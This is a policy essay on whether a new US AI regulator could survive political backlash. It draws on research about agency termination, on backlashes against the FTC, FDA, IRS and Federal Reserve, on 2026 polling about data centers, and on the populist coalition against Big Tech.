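Supporters of Trump's approach can argue that democracy requires elected control of AI. On this view, how much risk of a cyberattack to accept in return for faster medical research is a question of values, and a scientist's answer deserves no more weight than a nurse's. Chief Justice Roberts's argument that voters should know whom to blame also applies here. Townhall (2026) argues that existing agencies should deal with concrete harms and, like Sacks, warns of regulatory capture. A president can also act within hours, while a commission may have to wait for a quorum.

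Democratic critics reply that elected control does not have to mean control by one person. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, the Hindustan Times reports. Elected politicians would also be the ones to pass a statute, and a chief of staff could not decide when it expires.

The democratic defense of presidential control is stronger for decisions than for findings. Suppose government scientists conclude that a new model could help someone poison a city's water, and the president lets the company release it anyway. He has a democratic claim to make that choice, but voters cannot judge it if the White House withholds the finding. Congress could leave the decision with him and protect the scientists' right to publish.

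## Public attention and the survival of agencies

A law that protects scientists' right to publish is useful only while their agency exists, and American agencies close more often than most people think. Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist, reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had disappeared. But he counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed those that were created and closed in between.

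How long an agency lasts may depend partly on how well known it is, because voters who have never heard of an agency will neither resent nor defend it.

### How often agencies end

David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended (59 percent, although the article prints 62). Lewis counted an agency as ended if it vanished or if its name, location and functions all changed together. His count therefore includes some friendly reorganizations, such as the merger of several narcotics agencies into the Drug Enforcement Administration. The government also rarely stops doing the work of an agency it ends. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department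 of Transportation.

To learn what shortens an agency's life, Lewis estimated the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If a government creates 100 agencies and closes five in the first year, the hazard rate that year is 5 percent. If it closes five more in the second year, the rate rises to 5.3 percent, because only 95 agencies were left. The method can also include agencies that still existed when the data ended in 1997. One founded in 1990, for example, counts as having survived seven years.

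Lewis found that an agency's hazard rate was 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The rate was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when the parties shared power. The hazard rate was highest, with an increase of 236 percent, for an agency created when one party held both branches and later governed when the other party held both.

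For example, an agency with a baseline 5 percent risk of being closed each year has an 81 percent chance of lasting four years. That chance falls to 71 percent under a president of the other party, and to 48 percent after a complete change of party control. A party may close agencies its opponents built even without a popular revolt.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) predicts that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first and then falls. In the paper's model, politicians initially wait because they know little about a new agency, and closing it is costly and hard to undo. They then learn from its rare appearances in the news, which are usually for bad reasons. An agency that keeps failing closes fairly early, while one that goes years without a scandal comes to look reliable. One older theory held that agencies are weakest at birth and grow safer as they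 gain allies. Another implied that they are safest at birth, while the coalition that created them is still in power.

Their data on 398 agencies fit this model. The hazard rate started low, peaked at around five years, then fell, though some versions of the analysis put the peak as late as year twelve. The pattern held after they allowed for changes in party control. However, they did not test whether closures followed scandals, so another cause could produce the same curve.

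### Insulated agencies lasted longer

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that among agencies created between 1946 and 1997, insulated ones tended to last longer than others. This suggests that insulation does not usually provoke a revolt that destroys the agency.

| Feature of the agency | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years |
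| --- | --- |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | About 60%, compared with 20% for other agencies |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35%, compared with 25% |
| Law requires party balance | More than twice that of other agencies |
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 points higher than for agencies created by executive action |
| Run by a board or commission | About a third of that for agencies with a single head |

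The last row suggests that a commission structure alone does not protect an agency. Critics have long called boards slow and inefficient, which may make them easier to close. But commissions that also had fixed terms and party balance lasted longer than other agencies.

Lewis explains these results by arguing that an agency the president cannot steer stays closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. He assumes this link rather than measuring it, because no one has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies. Another possible explanation is that Congress insulated the agencies it already valued most. Lewis tried to rule this out by controlling for the type of work each agency did and whether the parties shared power when it began, but these controls are rough. His result on fixed terms is the least certain of those on insulation, and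 only 23 agencies had party balance.

The study is still strong evidence against the claim that insulation normally destroys an agency, but it doesn't measure capture. A captured agency such as Hungary's media authority would count as a survivor. Carpenter and Lewis also left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, partly because such cases were rare. That omission matters more now than it did in 2004, because the CFPB and other agencies were emptied in 2025. And every agency in the data operated under *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled, so fixed terms may now do much less to prolong an agency's life.

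### The case for obscurity and the case for fame

None of these studies measured *issue salience*, which is how much attention voters and the media pay to a subject at a given time. The best-known argument about it is Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares fights over corporate takeovers in several rich democracies. Culpepper found that when voters ignored the subject, politicians deferred to company managers, who knew it well and lobbied hard. Once voters began paying attention, politicians had something to gain by opposing the managers, and lobbying had less influence.

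An expert agency can benefit from a lack of public attention. A candidate will win few votes by promising to abolish a body that sets standards for pressure valves, because hardly anyone knows it exists. But organized companies also have the most influence when the public isn't paying attention, so an obscure regulator might escape populists while slowly coming to serve the industry it regulates.

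Obscurity also fails to protect an agency when a hostile party wins power and looks for easy targets. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology for more than twenty years. Many Republicans thought it had strayed beyond its job into areas such as health care, but this did not matter while Democrats held Congress. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and closed the office the next year. They said they were saving money, and few voters had any reason to object.

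Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the 2004 study with Lewis, argues in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that fame can protect agencies. He says they gain real independence when many different groups believe that they can do something nobody else can. Politicians who attack them then hurt themselves politically, even if the law allows the attack. One of his examples is Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, who fed preservatives to a group of young volunteers, nicknamed the "Poison Squad", to see whether the chemicals made them ill. The press loved the experiment, and Wiley also won over women's clubs, doctors and state food officials. In 1906 Congress gave his bureau the job of enforcing a new food and drug law.

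An agency can be famous or popular without having this kind of reputation. The CDC was among the best-known agencies in the country in 2021, but public support for it had come to depend on party. The National Park Service was popular and still lost many of its staff in 2025. Wiley's supporters, by contrast, were organized, came from different parts of society and knew what they would lose without him.

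### Britain's "bonfire of the quangos"

In October 2010 Britain's new coalition government published its review of 901 public bodies, which the press calls quangos. It planned to abolish 192 and merge 118 others. Ministers argued that elected politicians should answer for what government does. A body could stay at arm's length only if it did a technical job, had to be politically impartial, or had to establish facts independently. This was a large attack on insulated bodies in the name of accountability, but it came from established parties and was not a response to a mass revolt.

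Several bodies survived because their defenders noticed the threat in time. The House of Lords fought the abolition of the Youth Justice Board, which oversees how courts and prisons treat young offenders, and the government gave way in November 2011. The government also planned to end the separate existence of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, but decided to keep it in 2013 after consulting patients and scientists and meeting strong opposition. The Authority's survival is encouraging for anyone who wants a licensing body for a controversial technology.

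Public attention did not save every agency. The UK Film Council closed in 2011 even though Clint Eastwood had written to the government on its behalf. Eastwood could attract headlines but, unlike the Youth Justice Board's defenders, he could not hold up a bill.

Evidence from a wider group of British bodies suggests that media attention can also increase the risk of closure. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies, which do the practical work of ministries, when an earlier minister had created them. Heavy media attention strengthened this tendency, probably because a new minister can make more of a mark by closing a well-known agency. Meeting performance targets made no detectable difference, but greater control over their own money gave agencies some protection.

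Public Health England shows how quickly public attention can endanger an agency. The government created it in 2013 inside the health ministry, and few people outside the health service had heard of it before the pandemic. In August 2020, after months of criticism over testing, the health secretary announced that he would replace it. The government was arguably responsible for some of the testing failures, which gave ministers another motive to close the agency.

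An agency's survival may depend as much on who follows news about it as on how many people do. Anthony Bertelli and Andrew Sinclair studied newspaper coverage of the bodies in the 2010 review and argue that an agency's prominence among each party's supporters influences whether a government closes it. A government takes a much greater political risk when it closes a body its own voters value than when it closes one that only the opposition's voters read about.

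Legislatures can also respond to public attention by supervising an agency more closely, without closing it or taking it over. Christel Koop studied about a hundred independent agencies in the Netherlands and found that those dealing with politically salient issues had more duties to report and explain themselves.

### How much attention AI gets

AI has been a prominent political issue since at least the November 2026 midterms. NBC News asked voters about data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters. The two networks have long shared an exit poll, so this is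 probably the same finding reported twice. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had noted that no exit poll could yet show whether people voted with data centers in mind.

The 56 percent is easy to misread because a voter can call any number of subjects a major factor. Roughly nine in ten said the same about the cost of living and about government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). When pollsters make people choose, few pick AI. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 3 percent put it second, while 46 percent put the cost of living first or second.

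Opposition to data centers has grown much faster than AI's rank as an issue would suggest. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* gives two earlier figures, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives a later one from a survey of 1,000 adults.

| Date | Poll | Opposed to data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Annenberg, reported by PBS | 49% |
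| Summer 2026 | Reported by PBS | 61% |
| August 2026 | Survey in Talking Points Memo | 65% |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll, reported by Nazzaro and Frazin | 76% |

These polls differ in wording and in who answered, and the last covers only people who voted, so the true rise may be smaller than 27 points.

Most of this anger is about the data centers themselves. When the August survey asked opponents for their reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, such as noise, and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A family worried about its electricity bill may have no opinion on how the government should test AI models for dangerous abilities. Still, voters connect data centers with AI more generally. CBS found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose having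 a data center nearby.

The issue has begun to divide people by party but is not fully partisan. In August, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed local data centers. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. Data centers may have changed how people planned to vote, or people who had already turned against Trump may have adopted his opponents' position on data centers.

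### Could an AI body stay out of sight?

An AI agency could probably do much of its daily work unnoticed. If only one voter in a hundred ranks AI as the top issue, very few will read a technical standard for testing models. The US center that tests AI models has worked with little attention from voters.

A body with power to license or halt AI systems would lose the protection of obscurity with its first unpopular decision, just as it made powerful enemies. Suppose it suspends a model that millions of people use at work. The company can tell all of them, on their own screens, who is responsible, and a party leader can do the same with one speech. A serious accident could also end the body's obscurity suddenly, as the pandemic did for Public Health England.

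Politicians are already competing over AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to keep the issue for themselves. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Legislators would have little reason to do these things under quiet politics.

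For now, public attention would probably help a new regulator, because people are angry at AI companies rather than at the officials who oversee them. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that alarm about AI would lead to demands for oversight, as alarm about earlier technologies had. But that attention could hurt a regulator that approved a model that later caused a disaster, or that took away a tool people relied on.

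If an AI body cannot count on obscurity, it needs a reputation before its first crisis, and the findings on agency survival suggest how long it might have to build one. Agencies have been safer when the parties shared power, as they will from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. But the risk of termination has usually peaked around an agency's fifth year, which a body created in 2027 would reach in 2032. By then one party might control the whole government.

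The AI authority would therefore have perhaps five years to win supporters in both parties. Hospitals and power companies could support it if its warnings had helped them stop attacks on their systems. Regular public reports on its tests would also help, because people could then judge it by more than its first scandal. If Democrats alone created the authority and only their voters came to value it, a Republican government would lose little support by closing it.

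## Backlashes that reformed expert agencies

Since the late 1970s, angry campaigns have forced changes at the FTC, the FDA, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Federal Reserve, but all four still exist. The revolts hit agencies both with and without insulated leaders, since the heads of the FTC and the Federal Reserve had for-cause protection when the campaigns began and those of the FDA and IRS did not.

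### The Federal Trade Commission and children's advertising

For most of the 1970s, Congress complained that the FTC was too timid, according to the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars. In 1975 Congress confirmed the commission's power to write rules for whole industries. The commission began sixteen rules in the next sixteen months, as *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss* (2022) recounts. In 1978, after three advocacy groups petitioned it, it proposed limits on television advertising:

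- no advertisements to audiences with many children too young to understand what advertising is for;
- no advertisements to older children for the sugary foods that do most harm to teeth;
- health or nutrition messages, paid for by the advertisers, to balance advertisements for other sugary foods.

Companies stood to lose sales, and other critics thought the government was doing a parent's job. A Washington Post editorial said the plan would make the FTC "a great national nanny". Westen, who ran the rulemaking, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting companies fought it, as did wheat farmers and even cigarette makers, who feared they would be next. He puts the opponents' fund at $16 million, a quarter of the FTC's budget, while *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss* gives $30 million.

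Accounts differ on whether the public shared this anger. Beales (2004), who then headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, argues in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* that lobbying alone could not have produced such a reaction and that people saw the proposal as gross overreach. Herrine (2021) replies in *The Folklore of Unfairness* that the FTC's initiatives were popular and that the businesses they threatened led the backlash. The proposal's details were hard to defend. Westen writes that a ban covering only programs whose viewers were at least half young children would have applied to a single show, *Captain Kangaroo*. To cover Saturday morning television, the FTC would have had to include programs whose audiences were more than 80 percent older children and adults.

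The companies wanted Congress to stop the rule, and some industries asked for exemptions from the FTC's authority. Late in 1979 Congress barred the commission from finishing any rule for thirty days. On 1 May 1980 the commission's funding lapsed, and its lawyers began packing their case files. The House voted 284–96 that day to give it emergency funding.

The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 followed four weeks later. It barred the FTC from using unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising and, for three years, from starting any new rule that treated advertising as unfair. It narrowed a planned rule on funeral homes and let the commission study insurance only when a congressional committee asked. Congress also gave itself 90 days to veto any FTC rule by a vote of both houses. But the act raised the commission's spending limit from $70 million in 1980 to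 $80 million in 1982, an increase slightly below inflation.

President Carter thought it was unconstitutional for the bill to let Congress veto Federal Trade Commission rules, but he signed it because "the very existence of this agency is at stake" (Carter 1980, *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313*). The Senate had approved the bill 74–15, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. In 1982 Congress used the veto to block a rule requiring used-car dealers to disclose known defects, but the courts soon struck the veto down.

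The act saved the commission and left most of its power to write rules intact. The commission lost more after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and appointed James Miller as chairman. Miller had led a transition team that wanted far fewer rules and noted in a memo that most of its plans needed no new law. According to *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*, staff time spent on rulemaking fell from 89 work-years in 1976 to 25 in 1982 and 12 in 1988. The commission issued only two consumer protection rules of this kind in the decade.

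The FTC's other work suffered less. Langenfeld and Scheffman, both former FTC economists, argue that the agency enforced antitrust law more actively in the 1980s than people generally believe. Its standing in Congress took longer to recover. Beales notes that Congress did not formally reauthorize the agency for more than a decade. But in 2003, when a judge blocked its new Do Not Call list for telemarketing, Congress took only days to pass a law supporting the list.

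### The Food and Drug Administration and AIDS

By the summer of 1988, AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, and the FDA had approved only one drug against HIV. *A Revolutionary Partnership*, an account by the drug company Genentech, reports that applications for new medicines waited 25 to 30 months for review. Patients who joined a trial might receive a placebo, and many expected to die before the trial ended.

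On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters from ACT UP, an AIDS activist group, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested 176 of them. The protesters wanted faster approvals, free access to drugs that had passed the first stage of safety testing, and an end to trials in which some patients unknowingly took a placebo. They also wanted trials to include people from every background and at every stage of infection.

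Within two weeks of the protest, the FDA issued rules to speed up the review of drugs for life-threatening illnesses, though it had begun preparing them earlier. It then developed a "parallel track", which gave experimental drugs to some patients who could not join a trial. A 1992 regulation on "accelerated approval" let the agency approve a drug on early evidence, such as a rise in immune cells, but required the company to confirm later that patients benefited. That year Congress also required drug companies to pay fees that help the FDA hire more reviewers. Patients also gained a formal role. Grossman (2015), in *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*, notes that the committees advising the FDA often include a patient representative who can vote.

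It is unclear how much of this the activists caused. According to POZ, a magazine about HIV, David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, seemed to suggest at an anniversary event that the agency would have approved the new drugs in due time anyway. The activist Peter Staley objected that ACT UP had designed the parallel track and that many reforms came before Kessler took office. The timing of the 1988 rules suggests that the agency was already reforming, but the activists clearly influenced what it did next.

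GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. But faster access also meant weaker evidence about some drugs. About 16,000 people took an AIDS drug called ddI through the parallel track. The Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members founded, later concluded that ddI had a modest benefit and caused rare but fatal inflammation of the pancreas. The group believed that a much larger trial could have settled the question in six months instead of three years.

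Accelerated approval has had similar problems in other diseases. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer on early evidence. It withdrew that approval in 2011 after further trials failed to show that the drug helped these patients live longer. Patient influence can also go too far, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* calls for a closer look at its proper limits.

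Some activists came to see the danger themselves. One recalls in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that they "quickly realized that access to drugs alone was insufficient to save our lives". They studied clinical trial design with statisticians' help and pressed for proof that drugs worked. They were unusual opponents for a regulator because they attacked its slowness but needed it to catch useless drugs.

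### The Internal Revenue Service and the Senate hearings

The case against the IRS began with ordinary mismanagement. The agency had spent $4 billion on computers that could not work together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRS*, and GAO had sent Congress more than 40 critical or routine reports on it. In 1997 a bipartisan commission recommended a board of outsiders to oversee the agency.

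The Senate Finance Committee, led by Republican William Roth, turned these complaints into a national scandal. At hearings in September 1997 and the following spring, some witnesses testified from behind screens to hide their identities. They accused officials of pursuing vendettas against taxpayers and of going easy on companies that employed their former colleagues. The acting commissioner apologized to taxpayers during the first hearings, and a new commissioner from business soon began planning a reorganization.

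Most critics of the IRS wanted better service and fairer treatment, but in June 1998 the House voted 219–209 to abolish most of the federal tax code by the end of 2002. The Senate never agreed. The IRS Restructuring and Reform Act, which President Clinton signed that July, was milder and passed the Senate 96–2. It created an oversight board, gave the commissioner a five-year term and strengthened taxpayers' rights in disputes. It also required the IRS to fire employees for any of ten kinds of misconduct, such as threatening an audit for personal gain, unless the commissioner chose a lesser penalty.

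Official reviews later undermined the most dramatic testimony. GAO finished its investigation in 1999, but the IRS kept the report confidential for nearly a year, The American Prospect reported. The law was two years old by the time the report came out. GAO found that witnesses had some of their facts right, but it could not confirm the alleged vendettas. William Webster, a former FBI director whom the IRS had asked to examine its criminal investigators, did not find a pattern of abuse either.

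The agency did become more helpful. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2010) concluded that it had moved from putting enforcement first to a culture of customer service. But IRS figures show how far enforcement fell:

| Action | 1997 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property seizures | 10,090 | 74 |
| Levies on wages and bank accounts | 3.7 million | 0.2 million |
| Share of individual returns audited | 1.28% | 0.49% |

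The law was only one cause of the drop in enforcement, because the IRS had also been losing staff and had moved some of those who remained to customer service. Still, employees told GAO that they feared the firing rule and that it made them slower to act. A plumber who paid all his taxes got politer service, but he also had to compete with rivals who had less reason to pay theirs. Levies took about ten years to return to their 1997 level, and seizures never came close to theirs. The IRS survived, but for a few years it did much less of the work that people disliked, even though that work was necessary.

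### The Federal Reserve after the financial crisis

In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent heavily to stop the financial system from collapsing. It helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG, and its emergency loans peaked at more than $1 trillion. It refused to name many of the borrowers, so families losing their homes could see that banks were getting help but not which banks or on what terms.

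Ron Paul, a Republican congressman who wanted to abolish the Federal Reserve, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator who wanted to know where its money had gone, became allies in pushing for an audit of the central bank. More than 300 of the 435 House members cosponsored Paul's bill for a full audit. Outside accountants already checked the Fed's accounts, but Paul also wanted the Government Accountability Office to be able to evaluate decisions on interest rates, which a 1978 law barred it from doing.

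The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 met part of this demand. It ordered GAO audits of the Federal Reserve's crisis lending and of its governance. It also required the Fed to name its emergency borrowers and to publish details of later loans after a delay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, GAO may look for waste, fraud and abuse but still may not evaluate the economic merits of monetary policy.

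Dodd-Frank also limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The Federal Reserve now needs the Treasury secretary's approval, and it must lend through programs open to a broad group of borrowers, so it cannot create a program to save a single company. These limits reduce the chance of a secret favor to one bank, but they could slow a rescue when one firm's failure threatens others. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve still launched large emergency programs within days. That November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of them, although the Federal Reserve wanted to keep them all.

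Bills to widen the audits kept failing. In 2015 the House passed one that would have removed the remaining limits on GAO. It would also have made the Federal Reserve compare its interest rate decisions with a formula, with departures triggering audits and testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2016 a similar Senate bill from Rand Paul, Ron Paul's son, got 53 votes to 44, short of the 60 it needed. Taylor (2016), in *Senate rejects Rand Paul's 'Audit the Fed' legislation*, reported that Sanders joined Paul. Opponents argued that the audits would bring politics into interest rate decisions, and that GAO had already carried out more than 100 reviews since the crisis, according to Dodd Frank Update.

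Of the four cases, the Federal Reserve case comes closest to a revolt against insulation itself, because the critics objected to the secrecy the law allowed. Congress required more disclosure but left the Federal Reserve in control of interest rates. That did not satisfy the Pauls, but it removed the complaint that had brought most other members to their side.

### Why these agencies survived

All four agencies survived, so any feature they share may be just as common among agencies that did not. They also do work that almost any government needs: collecting taxes, managing the currency, checking medicines and policing fraud. Comparing them with USAID and the CFPB, two agencies that fared much worse in 2025, helps test which features mattered.

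| Agency | What the main critics wanted | Who led | Both parties? | Did the agency give ground early? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC | An end to certain rules | Congress | Yes | No |
| FDA | Faster approvals | Activists, then the agency and Congress | Yes | Yes |
| IRS | Better service and fairer treatment | Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Reserve | Disclosure, and for some a say over interest rates | Congress | Yes | Partly |
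| USAID | An end to most of its work | President | No | It had no time to |
| CFPB | An end to most of its work | President | No | It had no time to |

Early concessions explain the least about why agencies survived. The FTC survived even though its staff did not recommend dropping the children's advertising rule until 1981, after the shutdown. Concessions may have improved the terms on which agencies survived, since the FDA came out of its backlash with more money and the FTC with new restrictions. But an agency can make concessions only if its critics are willing to negotiate, and USAID's headquarters closed within about two weeks of the president's first order.

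Bipartisan support could explain every case in the table, but it may be more a result of moderate demands than a cause of moderate outcomes. On 11 May 2010 the Senate voted 96–0 for Sanders's proposal for a one-time audit of the crisis lending, and on the same day it rejected a broader audit 62–37. The senators and the agency were the same in both votes, but only the narrower demand won over both parties.

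An agency facing a backlash may not survive even if Congress leads the reform, both parties support it and the agency makes early concessions. In 1978 Congress voted, with large majorities in both parties, to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge. The board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, had already begun loosening its controls and supported the law. The board closed at the end of 1984 because few people in power still wanted the government to set air fares. They did want safe aircraft, and the separate agency responsible for air safety carried on.

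The cases therefore best support the explanation that agencies survive when those who could close them still want the work done. The FDA's critics wanted better drug approval, and most of the IRS's critics wanted a fairer tax collector. The FTC's opponents hated particular rules, but Congress still wanted someone to pursue fraud. Public opinion seems to matter less, except when it changes the minds of those in power.

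Whether Congress or the president leads a backlash still matters, because it determines how many people must agree before an agency's work stops. Ron Paul and the opponents of the tax code needed majorities in both houses and never got them. A president can often begin with an order to the staff. The FTC faced both kinds of pressure within two years. Congress shut it down for a day and blocked one major rule, but Reagan's appointees then halted most of its rulemaking without any new law.

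## Populists against Big Tech as allies of AI regulation

The expert agencies that survived earlier backlashes survived mostly because the people who could close them still wanted the work done. An AI regulator might find similar support among populists who distrust Big Tech, the largest technology companies. In 2025 and 2026 these populists beat the industry in the Senate and in dozens of towns. But most of them ask for bans, lawsuits or presidential orders, which would leave little for an independent body of experts to decide.

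### An alliance of right and left

On 15 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts a right-wing podcast, spoke one after the other at a Washington conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organized the conference. According to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, the other speakers included Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican Representative Chip Roy, the president of a teachers' union and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

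The speakers had different reasons for attending. Sanders thinks "AI oligarchs" are racing to automate people's jobs. Bannon mixes hostility to elites with religion. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quotes him saying that the people building AI want money, power and "eternal life" because they reject the Judeo-Christian West. He is also a nationalist, and WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he called at the conference for expelling all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

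Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, treats AI mainly as a dangerous product. He wants to keep companion chatbots away from children and, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), ban driverless vehicles to protect truck drivers' jobs.

Local opposition to data centers often starts with concern about utility bills. Jamil Davis, who organizes Black voters in northern Florida, told Capital B (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people almost always brought up utility costs and data centers when he knocked on their doors. In Memphis, Black-led groups have fought pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

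### The fight over state laws

The coalition's best-known victory protected existing state rules. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, and the Senate version threatened to withhold broadband money from states that enforced such rules. The Senate removed the moratorium by a vote of 99-1. Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and conservative and liberal research groups, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's senior Democrat. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied senators.

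Blackburn had looked for a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion, but decided that his wording would still let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the coalition's strength. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* notes that even Cruz voted to remove it, and a senator could vote to let states regulate AI without wanting federal regulation.

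Supporters of *preemption*, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, kept pushing for it. Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill late in 2025 but left it out. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The coalition faced a harder choice in September 2026, when Senate negotiators offered a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft. Members of the coalition who most want a strong regulator might accept that trade, but those who fought for the states' right to regulate AI would have to give up what they had won. Lawmakers still had not settled the question in early December, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*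 (AP, 2026).

### Forty of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave an early count of 45 measures. By the next morning, 33 restrictive measures had passed, six more seemed likely to pass, five places had reported no results and one had voted no. Many reports say only that 33 of the 45 passed, which can be misread as meaning that twelve failed.

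National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a guide for developers, gives a later count of 41 measures and reports that voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other trackers count slightly more. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 restrictive measures approved, 21 of them in Ohio. The exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters decided against requiring extra review of large industrial projects.

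Most measures fell short of a ban. Many apply only to sites that use more than about 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction outright, though its headline says all ten states did. State law also often protects projects that already have approval.

The 40 wins out of 41 are weaker evidence of opinion across the country than they might seem. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, so the votes mostly took place where opponents were already organized. The results do show how strongly those opponents felt. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, yet the companies lost almost everywhere.

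One measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The voters who passed it took a decision away from elected officials, as a legislature does when it insulates an agency, but they set a fixed rule that they can change themselves instead of delegating the decision to experts they cannot dismiss. Zürn's account of populism would lead us to expect voters to resent this kind of insulation much less than delegation to experts.

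### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily to influence AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, counts among its donors the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a committee in the Public First network, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives both networks' spending and election results.

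| Network | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First, mostly because it chose safe seats. It lost most of the competitive races it entered, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Committees tied to the network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had expected to hold.

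The industry did better in primaries, where few people vote and many candidates are unknown. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June despite $15 million from Public First. But Brockman canceled a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

Spending also failed to win the industry reliable allies. The industry network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

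Democrats who campaigned against Big Tech won in places the party had long struggled to carry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) cites Sherrod Brown's Senate victory in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa's election as governor of Texas. But Democrats did well across the country that year, so nobody can say how many votes came from anger at the industry.

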